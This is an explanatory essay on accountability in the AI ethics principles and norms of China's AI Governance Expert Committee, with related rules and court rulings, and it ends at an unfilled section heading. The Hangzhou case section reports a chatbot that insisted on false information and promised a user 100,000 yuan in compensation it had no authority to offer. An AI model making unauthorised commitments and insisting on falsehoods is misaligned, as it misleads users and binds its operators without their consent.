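# Shared responsibility and accountability in the principles and norms of China's AI Governance Expert Committee

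## The committee, its two documents and their words for responsibility

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which works under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, advises on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). On 17 June 2019 it published eight Governance Principles, subtitled "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The sixth is "shared responsibility" (共担责任). On 25 September 2021 it published the Ethical Norms, which have 25 articles. Under Article 3(5), humans are the final responsible party (最终责任主体). Neither text is law. In both, the committee asks for an accountability mechanism (问责机制), which is a way to find out who is answerable for an outcome and make them answer for it.

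### Founding, members and standing

Sources differ on the month in which the committee began. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019. The introduction to *Translation* (2019), an English version of the principles by the Washington think tank New America, gives March, citing the committee's chairman, Xue Lan. Both dates could be right if the decision to form the committee came in February and its first meeting in March. The government office in charge of China's AI plan did hold its 2019 work conference on 15 February, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. But CSET does not mention the governance committee in connection with that conference, so this explanation is a guess, and "early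 2019" is the safer date.

That same office, the New Generation AI Development Plan Promotion Office, founded the committee, according to the preface to the Chinese original, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). New America credits the ministry instead. The two accounts differ little because the office is inside the ministry, although it brings together representatives of 15 ministries and commissions.

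Xue Lan was dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University when the principles came out. New America lists six other first members:

- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an online retailer
- Yin Qi, Megvii, a company known for facial recognition

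Two of the seven therefore worked for the kind of company that the principles address. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the members as experts from "different universities and research institutions" and does not mention the company ties. Xue also sits on the separate 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee, which advises the government on developing AI.

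The committee drafted the principles after an online call for suggestions, rounds of expert discussion and a wider consultation. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting. Other organizations were producing similar documents at the time. In the last days of May 2019 alone, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its "Beijing AI Principles" and an industry alliance released a draft pledge on self-discipline.

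The last three articles of the Ethical Norms, which the ministry posted as 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), come closest to defining the standing of the two texts. Under Article 23, the committee interprets the Norms and guides their implementation. Under Article 24, government departments, companies, universities and associations "may" (可) write more detailed norms. Article 25 puts the text into effect on the day of publication and provides for revision as circumstances change. No article sets a penalty or gives anyone the power to impose one. The translators' introduction to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out both gaps.

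Both texts are finished documents from an advisory body, but AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, gives them status labels that don't fit. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the 2021 text as "proposed" and not yet enacted. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the 2019 text as "enacted", though "aspirational". The Norms have been in effect since 2021, though only as guidance, and the Principles contain no provision on entry into force.

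Guidance can still have influence. The Berlin think tank MERICS, in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, called the Governance Principles the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. In October 2019 Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, listed the committee and its principles among the ministry's achievements, as evidence of China's basic attitude to responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). A year after the principles were published, Xue told Dou (2020), in *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*, that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on them, but that firms needed to do more, above all on user privacy. Xue was speaking about his own committee's work, and internal policies are evidence only of adoption on paper.

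### Duty, accountability and liability

Much of what follows depends on the meaning of the Chinese word 责任 (zeren), which can be a duty, responsibility in the general sense, or legal liability. Chinese lawyers narrow it with a qualifier, as in 民事责任 (civil liability) and 刑事责任 (criminal liability). Without a qualifier, only the context shows which sense is meant. English has separate words for these senses, and it helps to keep them distinct.

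Suppose the handle of a café's kettle snaps and boiling water scalds a customer. Before the accident, the owner had a *responsibility* to keep the equipment in good order. *Accountability* begins after the accident, when the owner must explain it to someone entitled to ask, such as a safety inspector, and accept the consequences. *Liability* is a legal duty, enforceable in court, to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

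If the customer sues the owner, the claim will usually rest on *fault liability*. The customer normally has to prove that the owner was careless, for instance that a waiter had reported the loose handle and the owner did nothing. A claim against the manufacturer can rest on *strict liability*, which does not depend on fault, so a manufacturer who took every reasonable care may still have to pay. The customer has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn.

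A person can be responsible for something, and answer for it fully, without owing anyone money, and can also owe money without being to blame. When drafters only use the word 责任, readers have to work out which of these they meant.

### The 2017 plan and the 2018 white paper

The committee could build on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan was mainly a programme for making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, but in its chapter on supporting measures the State Council also ordered research into how to establish civil and criminal liability where AI is in use. Here 责任 is qualified as civil and criminal, so it clearly means legal liability. The State Council also wanted "a traceability and accountability system", as *Full Translation* (2017) puts it. That translation is by DigiChina, a project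 that translates Chinese technology policy. The State Council gave priority to safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots.

In the same sentence of the plan, the State Council asked for clarity about 人工智能法律主体, literally the "legal subject" of AI. A legal subject is whoever can hold rights and owe duties in law, such as a person or a company. DigiChina's English version has "the main body of AI", which hides the legal question. The Chinese can mean that the law should settle which people or companies hold the rights and duties connected with an AI system, or whether the system could be a legal subject itself. The State Council did not choose between these readings in 2017. Four years later the committee named humans as the final responsible party, which gave an answer in ethics but not in law.

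Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council described two levels of supervision, giving equal weight to accountability for design and oversight of use. It also wanted tougher discipline for abuse of data, invasion of privacy and unethical conduct. The plan set deadlines of 2020 for ethical norms in some areas and 2025 for a first set of AI laws. The committee's two texts belong to the ethical part of that programme and do not include the tougher discipline.

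A second forerunner was a white paper on AI standardisation, *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）*, which the China Electronics Standardization Institute (中国电子技术标准化研究院) published in January 2018. The compilers listed on its title page include universities, research institutes, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. The white paper is more direct about liability than the committee would be. Its second ethical principle, after human interests, is a "principle of liability", in Jeffrey Ding's wording in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Under this principle, it should be possible to hold the developers or their department accountable in development, and there should be a reasonable system of liability and compensation in application.

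Each level has its own principle. For developers it is transparency, because nobody can allocate liability for a decision without knowing how and why the system made it. For those who apply AI, the compilers proposed "consistency of rights and responsibilities". Under this principle, companies keep proper records of necessary business data and submit to supervision of their algorithms and review of their commercial applications. In return, they may protect their core parameters as trade secrets or intellectual property. (MERICS counts this as a third principle alongside human interest and liability, but in the translation it sits under liability.) The compilers admitted that this arrangement was not yet working. They wrote that engineers and design teams tended to ignore ethical issues, and that the protection of trade secrets was out of balance with transparency.

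They also wanted specific rights and obligations for three groups: developers, product makers or service providers, and end users. The committee kept accountability and the idea of dividing responsibility by role, but did not include liability and compensation in its general principles.

### The two clauses in Chinese

The sixth Governance Principle has four sentences. In the first, the committee asks developers (研发者), users (使用者) and other related parties to have a strong sense of social responsibility and self-discipline, and to comply strictly with laws, ethics and standards. Responsibility (责任) here is an attitude. The second sentence is about institutions. In it, the committee calls for an accountability mechanism and for steps to "make clear the responsibilities" (明确……的责任) of developers, users, recipients (受用者) and others. Under the third, those who apply AI should secure people's right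 to know (知情权) and give notice of possible risks and effects. In the fourth, the committee asks for precautions against the use of AI for illegal activities.

Most of the substance is in the second sentence, which has no grammatical subject. This is common in Chinese official prose, but here it leaves unclear who is to establish the mechanism. It could be a ministry, the courts, an industry association or each company for itself. There is also no rule for dividing responsibility among the parties.

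Article 3(5) of the Ethical Norms is denser. Its heading, 强化责任担当, means roughly "strengthen the shouldering of responsibility", and the word "shared" has gone. The rest is one sentence with seven parts:

1. Uphold that humans are the final responsible party.
2. Make clear the responsibilities of stakeholders (利益相关者).
3. Raise awareness of responsibility in every respect.
4. Practise self-examination and self-discipline at each stage of the AI life cycle.
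5. Establish an accountability mechanism.
6. Do not avoid "responsibility review" (责任审查).
7. Do not escape the responsibility that one ought to bear (应负责任).

Parts two and five repeat the 2019 text almost word for word, so after two years the accountability mechanism was still to be established. The Norms replace the three named roles with the general word "stakeholders", although later articles set out duties by type of activity. The first part and the last two are new. It appears that someone will review responsibility and that those under review should cooperate, but the committee did not specify who would conduct the review or by what standard.

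### What hangs on the translation

The word 责任 occurs six times in Article 3(5), including the heading. CSET's translators use "accountability" in the heading and some form of "responsible" or "responsibility" the other five times. They call humans the "ultimately responsible entities" and write that people should not avoid "investigations into responsibility". In the third-party translation on AGORA, which uses both liability and responsibility, humans are the "ultimate liable subjects" and the investigations are "liability reviews", but stakeholders have "responsibilities".

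To an English reader, "liable subjects" sounds like a legal rule about who pays, enforceable in court, while "responsible entities" sounds like a statement of ethics. The ethical reading fits the rest of the text better, although the legal one has some support. Chinese legal drafters use terms like 责任主体 for the party who bears a liability, and the State Council had used 责任 for civil and criminal liability in the plan that the Norms are meant to carry out. But the ministry introduced the Norms as "ethical guidance" (伦理指引), and the neighbouring phrases concern awareness and self-discipline. Even 审查, the "review" in "liability reviews", need not involve a court, since Article 10 uses the same word for developers examining their own work. The subject of the phrase is also humankind (人类), which cannot be sued. "Final responsible party" is therefore the safer translation. On either reading, the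 clause gives an injured person no claim, because the committee cannot make law.

The Chinese text of the sixth Governance Principle lists developers, users and recipients, but two English versions translate these roles differently. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) calls the third group "beneficiaries". China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which appeared on the day of publication, lists "researchers, developers, users, and relevant parties". It splits developers into two roles and includes recipients only under "relevant parties".

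The lost word, 受用, means to receive the use or benefit of something. If a hospital runs a diagnostic system, the hospital is the user and the patient is presumably the recipient. "Beneficiary" suggests someone who gains from the system and might fairly bear part of the responsibility. "Recipient" also covers a patient whom the system misdiagnoses, and it is hard to see what responsibility that patient should have. The committee did not define the term, and the 2021 Norms do not include this role.

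China Daily's version differs from the Chinese in two more places. It replaces the right to know with a statement that users and other stakeholders "should be informed" of risks "in advance", a timing requirement that is absent from the Chinese. It also describes illegal uses of AI as "strictly prohibited", where the committee wrote of guarding against (防范) them. Someone who read only this version would think the committee was stricter about illegal uses than it was, and would not learn that it had given responsibilities to the recipients of AI.

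## How the documents divide duties and propose to hold people to account

The committee organised the duties in the Ethical Norms by activity, rather than by the three roles it used in 2019 (developer, user and recipient). Each of the four activities has its own chapter.

| 2019 role | 2021 activity | What the activity includes | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Management | Planning, policy, law, technical standards, allocating resources, supervision | 5–9 |
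| Developer | Research and development | Scientific research, technology and product development | 10–13 |
| None | Supply | Producing, operating and selling AI products and services | 14–17 |
| User | Use | Buying, consuming and operating AI products and services | 18–22 |
| Recipient | None | | None |

The norms give suppliers and officials their own roles, whereas the 2019 principles could cover them only as "other related parties". One organisation can fall under several chapters of the norms. For example, a bank that builds a credit-scoring model and then runs it has the duties of both a developer and a user.

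The management chapter is mainly about the state, since it covers lawmaking, which companies do not do. AGORA describes the Norms as applying primarily to the private sector. That is fair based on the number of articles, but five of the 18 specific requirements are for those who govern.

The norms have no chapter for recipients. Recipients who buy or consume an AI service now count as users, and the rest have no role. This is defensible, because someone who is only affected by a system can hardly have duties towards it. But the earlier list of roles was also the only place where the committee had named such people.

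### The duties in Articles 5 to 22

Officials should govern AI without rushing for quick results (Article 5), set an example and answer public concerns (6), monitor risks and give early warning of them (8), and take the demands of all stakeholders seriously (9). Under Article 7, the most pointed of the five, officials should clarify the duties and limits of power in managing AI, and set out the conditions and procedures for using that power. They should protect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and safety, and the committee prohibits any improper use of power that infringes the lawful rights of a person or organisation. But the committee left officials to set the limits themselves and did not say who should check the result.

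Most of the duties for developers are aims, and the only thing the committee asks them to refuse outright is taking part in research that violates ethics. Developers should restrain themselves and review their own work (Article 10). AGORA's English version translates this review as "self-censorship", but in the Chinese original by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 the phrase means checking one's own research for ethical problems. Developers should also improve the quality of their data (11), make systems more transparent and reliable (12), and "strive" for systems free of discrimination (13).

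The supplier chapter is stricter. Suppliers must not use data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition (Article 14) or sell products that fall short of quality standards (Article 15). They must tell users that a product contains AI, state what it can and cannot do, and offer a simple way to switch the AI off (Article 16). Article 17, on emergencies, is the closest the committee comes to addressing money. Under it, suppliers should "study and draw up" plans or measures for compensating losses, but they decide whose losses to cover and how much.

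Users should assess a product before they use it (Article 18), learn its limits and avoid harming others even by accident (19), and never use it for illegal purposes (20). They should report security flaws, and even gaps in the law, to whoever can deal with them (21), and learn the skills for safe operation (22). Because "use" includes buying and consuming, these five articles apply equally to a teenager with a chatbot and to a hospital with a procurement department, which can reasonably be expected to carry out a formal assessment before use.

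### An invented example: the CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company trains a CV-screening tool on ten years of hiring records from one large employer. That employer rarely hired people from vocational colleges, so the tool learns to give them low scores. A vendor sells the tool to a supermarket chain, which uses it to decide whom to interview for store manager jobs. The tool rejects a woman with a vocational diploma and eight years' experience running shops, and nobody at the chain reads her CV.

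The software company has failed to meet Article 13 because it neither looked for bias in its data nor corrected it. Article 11 is less useful here, because the hiring records may be complete and accurate about whom the employer hired and still be biased. If the company kept no record of how it trained the tool, it has also fallen short of Article 12.

Article 15 calls for quality monitoring and evaluation, but the vendor never tried the tool on applicants from different kinds of college. However, the article lists harms to personal safety, property and user privacy, so a lost interview fits only under the "etc." (等) at the end of the list. The vendor more clearly breached Article 16, because it did not tell the chain that the tool had learned from a single employer. Article 17 also applies if other customers had already complained and the vendor ignored them.

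The chain bought the tool without assessing it or considering applicants' interests (Article 18), and did not learn its limits (Article 19). If someone in the personnel department later notices that no one from a vocational college ever gets an interview, the chain should tell the vendor and help solve the problem (Article 21).

The applicant did not manage, develop, supply or use the tool, so she appears in the Norms only as one of the people whose lawful rights others must respect. The vendor must disclose the AI to its user, the chain, but no article expressly requires anyone to tell her that software rejected her. Article 3(3) comes closest, with people's rights to know about and consent to the handling of their personal information. Those rights cover the data in her CV, but it is unclear whether they cover the score. Article 19 includes respect for people's right not to use AI, but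 that right is of little use to someone who does not know that AI is involved.

She was better placed under the 2019 text because she would have been a recipient, and the duty to secure people's right to know was not limited to users.

### The scattered parts of the accountability mechanism

In neither document did the committee describe the accountability mechanism in one place. A reader can still assemble most of one from separate articles.

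The documents' approach to accountability starts with records. Under the fifth Governance Principle, AI systems should "gradually achieve auditability, supervisability, traceability, and trustworthiness" (New America's translation). The committee repeated this in Article 12 of the Norms and added that systems should be verifiable and predictable. It kept the word "gradually" and set no deadline.

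*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) explains the purpose of such records more clearly. Huang Tiejun was one of the committee's first members. The paper describes "provenance", a record of where a system's training data, model and algorithm came from and how the system reached its decisions. After an accident, a government auditor could use that record to trace the step that went wrong and collect evidence about who was responsible. In the hiring case, it would lead to the old employer's files. Wu and colleagues also hold that people affected by a system's decisions, which would include the rejected applicant, have a right to understand the reasons. However, they found little research on provenance for AI and judged AI governance technology in general too immature for wide commercial use, which may be why the committee wrote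 "gradually".

Under the sixth Governance Principle, those who apply AI should also warn of possible risks and effects, and under Article 16, suppliers should state a product's limits. These warnings make it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance later.

Once a system is running, suppliers should monitor it and respond to feedback (Article 17), users should report the flaws they find (Article 21) and officials should watch for wider risks (Article 8). Suppliers should have an emergency procedure and a compensation plan ready in case something goes wrong. If it does, they should help the relevant parties intervene in the system as the law allows. Under Article 3(5), nobody should avoid a review of their responsibility.

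In the hiring case, the chain would report the pattern to the vendor, the vendor would suspend the tool, and the software company's records would show the cause. All of this depends on the goodwill of the three firms, and the applicant cannot start any of it.

### What the mechanism lacks

Besides the lack of enforcement and punishments that CSET notes, there are other gaps, and the hiring case brings them out.

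If the vendor and the software company blame each other, no investigating body has the job of examining their records or the power to demand them.

The documents also set no standard of fault. The software company should "strive" for a fair system, and it might argue that running one test for bias and finding none was enough. A court or regulator would need a measure of reasonable care, such as which groups to test for and how large a difference in scores is acceptable.

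The committee also did not address who bears the burden of proof, which may matter most to the applicant. The software company and the vendor hold the evidence of bias, so if she has to prove her case, she needs documents that she has no right to see. A rule that made the companies prove that the tool was sound would remove this disadvantage.

The documents also give no rule for dividing blame. The word "shared" in the sixth Governance Principle might suggest joint and several liability, under which everyone involved is liable for the whole loss. Suppose the applicant lost 90,000 yuan and the three firms were equally at fault. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole sum from the supermarket chain, which would then have to recover 60,000 from the other two firms and would bear that loss if they were bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the chain would owe her 30,000,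 and she would bear the risk of the other firms' bankruptcies.

In the committee's 2019 principles, "shared" responsibility means that every party has duties, and the accountability mechanism is supposed to make clear which duties belong to whom. That is closer to separating responsibilities than to pooling them. The Chinese legal term for joint and several liability, 连带责任, appears in neither the principles nor the norms. Including it would not have created such liability, because Article 178 of China's Civil Code allows it only where a statute or an agreement between the parties provides for it, and the committee's texts are neither.

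### Company policies and ethics reviews

In 2020, Xue Lan credited the Governance Principles with leading to internal company policies, but this is hard to check because Dou names no company that had adopted one. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, has an AI policy stating that humans bear final responsibility. This rule resembles Article 3(5), but that does not show that Xiaomi took it from the committee.

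The state has since created a firmer mechanism, ethics review, in which a panel examines a research project before it goes ahead. In September 2023, the science ministry and nine other ministries finalised trial measures covering science and technology in general, according to a note in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)*. Institutions review their own projects, and outside experts review high-risk projects again.

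Ten government departments then jointly issued measures specifically for AI, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported on 3 April. The Chinese text is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect on issue. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides a full unofficial translation.

The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for instance to human dignity, health or public order. (CSET's summary of an earlier draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, speaks of the "Communist Party-led social order", which is an interpretation; the final text has only "public order".) Companies, universities, research institutes and hospitals that do such work must set up an ethics committee. The procedure runs as follows:

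1. The project leader submits a plan, including data sources and algorithms, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. At least five committee members meet. They must include people with different backgrounds, such as AI technology, ethics and law.
3. Within 30 days, or longer in complex cases, the committee approves the project, sends it back for changes and another review, or refuses it.
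4. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, to the same committee.
5. The committee checks approved projects again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

An organisation without a capable committee can hire an outside service centre. Three kinds of project need a second review by experts whom the government convenes: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. These projects can skip the second review if they already need a licence or registration that takes ethics into account.

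The measures supply several of the missing parts. Before approval, a review committee must check whether logs record enough about data, algorithms and models to trace responsibility, which Article 12 of the Norms had asked developers to achieve "gradually". Officials can penalise violations under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information. Article 9 of the measures makes each organisation the responsible party (责任主体) for managing its own ethics reviews. The Norms had used nearly the same term for humankind as a whole, whereas the measures apply it to organisations, such as companies, that officials can summon.

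The weak point is the first reviewer, which works inside the organisation under review. The departments require "effective measures" to keep the reviewer independent, but it gets its staff, offices and money from the organisation.

In the hiring case, the software company's ethics committee would have to check how the developers selected the training data and whether the tool was objective in deciding who got access to opportunities. A competent reviewer could have found the problem before the sale. The supermarket chain, which only bought the tool, appears to fall outside the measures. The rejected applicant could report a violation through channels that authorities and organisations must keep open, but the measures include no right to compensation and no rule for dividing a loss among the firms.

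The evidence that these measures put the committee's mechanism into practice is mixed. Some of the measures' principles, such as "ensuring controllability and trustworthiness", repeat headings from the Norms word for word. But the departments did not list the Norms among the legal and policy bases of the measures, gave the committee no part in the work, and left "strengthen the shouldering of responsibility" out of the principles. Practice is also at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme to find workable ways of carrying out the reviews in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

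### Roles in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Separate guidance comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under its direction, the standards committee TC260 released an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version on 15 September 2025. The first version, which is in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), had separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key areas (such as hospitals) and general users (such as teenagers). The Expert Committee had not separated these two kinds of user in 2021.

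In version 2.0, the drafters rearranged the guidelines by life-cycle stage, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, sees this as a way to leave fewer gaps. The framework contains more than 30 measures, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a system, and operators should keep logs. The drafters also want channels for public complaints, which might give someone like the rejected applicant a place to start.

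Accounts differ on how far the division into roles remains. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists developers, service providers and users as the parties with security responsibilities. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, adds a fourth role for government authorities, which supervise the other three. Its list resembles the four activities of 2021 and again includes officials among those with duties. The change to life-cycle stages makes accountability harder because a stage can involve several organisations, so a measure for that stage does not by itself show who failed to carry it out.

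Version 2.0 is no more binding than the Norms, but that may soon change. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the first version, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. They expect China to turn the new version into binding standards faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. In an appendix to Version 2.0, the drafters call for controls at critical stages so that humans keep "the final decision-making authority". Article 3(5) of the Norms instead addresses who is accountable for the result.

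## Humans as the final responsible party, and how Chinese courts have treated the idea

Under Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms, people must be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time and shut a system down at any time, so that AI always stays under human control. Under Article 3(5), humans are the final responsible party. The committee did not explicitly connect the two provisions, but the second can easily be read as following from the first, because whoever can stop a system and lets it run must answer for what it does.

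### From control to responsibility

Article 3(4) is an instruction that people may fail to follow. If a company releases a system that nobody can stop, the argument for human responsibility still applies to the company, because giving up control was a human decision.

The idea that humans are the final responsible party is harder to apply when someone could have switched the system off but had no reason to. A CV-screening tool rejects an applicant in seconds, and an off switch does not help a personnel manager who does not know that anything is wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict its behaviour, so it seems unfair to blame them, and there may be nobody else to blame.

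One reply is to look for the fault earlier. Nobody at the software company foresaw this particular rejection, but somebody decided to sell a tool trained on one employer's records without testing it. Zhou (2026), in *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that criminal law in such cases should require more foresight than a vague unease but less than a specific prediction. Under Zhou's standard, designers and manufacturers should foresee a low, unspecific danger and build in precautions that are reasonable for the technology of the time. They are not excused just because the harm surprised them, but they may be if they also took good precautions. Some accidents will then be nobody's fault, and for those "final responsibility" can only mean that some human bears the loss.

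The other difficulty is what the political scientist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in 1980. The old employer, the engineers, the vendor and the supermarket chain each contributed to the rejection, and each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without the others. Control is also divided, since the vendor can withdraw the tool and the chain can stop using it, while the applicant can do neither. Article 3(5) assigns responsibility to humankind, so none of the contributors can blame the machine, but it gives no basis for choosing between them, and they can still blame each other.

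### Electronic persons and quasi-subjects

The idea of holding machines legally responsible once had serious support. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The nearest model is the company, which the law treats as a person with its own assets, so that victims have someone to sue. But a robot has no assets unless people provide them, for example through insurance.

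More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that robots were not comparable to companies because humans direct and represent a company. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use their robots' legal status to avoid liability. By October 2020 the Parliament considered legal personality for AI unnecessary.

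The question was open in China at the time. The State Council had raised the matter of AI's "legal subject" in July 2017. Four months later, in *AI development carries inherent legal risks*, Wang (2017) asked whether full legal responsibility for an injury caused by a robot would fall on the robot alone or on its designer, developer, owner or user. Wang, who teaches law, saw the European idea and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia as challenges to the traditional system of civil subjects. Wang called for legal preparation but did not say who should be responsible.

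Some Chinese scholars want to go beyond an ethics centred on humans alone. Luo and Li (2026), in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe three stages of AI. Today's specialised AI is a tool, and humans carry all the responsibility. With more general AI, humans and machines would make moral decisions together and share responsibility for them. A superintelligent system would be a "quasi-subject", and existing human ethics might no longer apply to it.

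Luo and Li draw on the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that technology shapes what people notice and do. Their case does not depend on machines having minds. For example, a driver who has used an assistance system for months becomes less alert, and the system's name may encourage too much trust. After a crash, the manufacturer points out that the driver had a duty to watch the road. Luo and Li think calling the system a mere tool hides its part in the outcome, so responsibility should be spread over the whole network of designers, users, technology and social setting.

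Luo and Li are right about the influence, but influence is not enough for responsibility. A speed bump also changes how people drive, but it isn't held responsible for what they do. The remedies Luo and Li propose include careful design, critical users, audits and clearer laws, and humans would have to carry out all of them. In practice, their dissent is compatible with Article 3(5), at least for the AI that exists today. Among lawyers, Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, rejects both legal subjectivity for AI as a basis for liability and a wider use of product liability. Wu prefers to ask whether the people involved were at fault, as a court in Hangzhou did.

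### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, give the fullest account of what followed. Liang objected, but the chatbot repeated the error and offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. When he gave it the admissions information from the university's website, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the chatbot.

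Liang argued that the false information had misled him and that the company owed him the promised compensation. The court first considered whether the promise was a declaration of intent, which is the legal term for a statement by which someone takes on an obligation. It gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- AI is not a civil subject. It cannot make such a declaration itself, or act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
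- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intentions.
- Given general social attitudes and business customs, Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

The second reason could lead to a different result in other cases. A shop that programs its chatbot to grant refunds is using it to convey the shop's intentions, and would probably have to pay those refunds.

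The court then chose fault liability over strict product liability. It classed the chatbot as a service because a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable quality standard exists for inspecting it. The court reasoned that the chatbot's text is not normally highly dangerous and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it will generate. The judges also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

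Liang complained of a missed chance to apply and of the cost of checking facts and enforcing his rights, which are purely economic losses. Under the fault rule, if the chatbot had damaged his reputation or property, that damage could itself have counted as evidence of a wrong. Because his losses were purely economic, the court had to ask whether the company had breached a duty of care, and it described three such duties. A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning where important interests are at stake. It must also take the technical measures that are usual in the industry to make answers more reliable.

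The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. The court found no fault, no proof of any loss, and no sign that the false information had influenced Liang's decisions. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said the duty regarding illegal content concerns results, so generating such content is itself a fault. For accuracy, a provider only has to make reasonable efforts.

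Sources disagree about the date of the ruling. Ivy Liang, a lawyer, puts it in January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), from the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, gives December 2025 and cites the court's announcement on 29 December that the judgment had taken effect, so January is too late. Parties normally have 15 days to appeal, and neither side did, so they probably received the judgment by mid-December. The full text was still unpublished in February 2026, and accounts of the reasoning rely on what the court released.

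A first-instance judgment in China does not bind other courts, although Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* calls this one a precedent. The court's reasoning is also in tension with the committee's. The Norms hold humans responsible for AI because humans control it, whereas the Hangzhou court judged the company less strictly partly because its control was limited. The court found that the AI was not responsible and ordered no human to pay. That was fair to Liang, who had proved no loss, but CTILS points out that the care a provider owes is still unsettled when a hallucination leads to mental harm or death, especially of a child.

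### Providers and users who lost

In another hallucination case, by contrast, courts at both first and second instance found the provider at fault. In September 2024 the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang searched for his own name on Baidu, China's main search engine. Its "AI smart answer" showed his photograph in a lawyer's robe and falsely stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. He complained repeatedly, but the false statements never fully disappeared, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable and that a provider of neutral technology should not be liable. Despite finding Baidu at fault, the courts awarded Li no money because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps.

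中财网's *"AI幻觉"一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), reprinted from the newspaper Workers' Daily, uses control to explain why Baidu lost when the Hangzhou company won. Baidu had gathered and processed information and displayed the result publicly, so the Nanjing court treated it as the producer and publisher of the content, with a higher duty to check it. The type of harm also differed, since Li's reputation was damaged while Liang could show no loss.

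Courts have also ruled against users. *AI生成不是免责事由* (2026), from the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院), describes a case in which a social media user asked an AI to write a video script about a livestreamer who had died, then published it unchanged. The script accused the streamer's team of pressing the streamer to work against medical advice. The user argued that the AI had written it from online reports. The court held that whoever publishes such text must check it, and ordered the user to apologise and pay some compensation. In practice, ruling out the machine as the responsible party meant that the user could not pass the blame to it.

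### The Supreme People's Court's opinions of 2026

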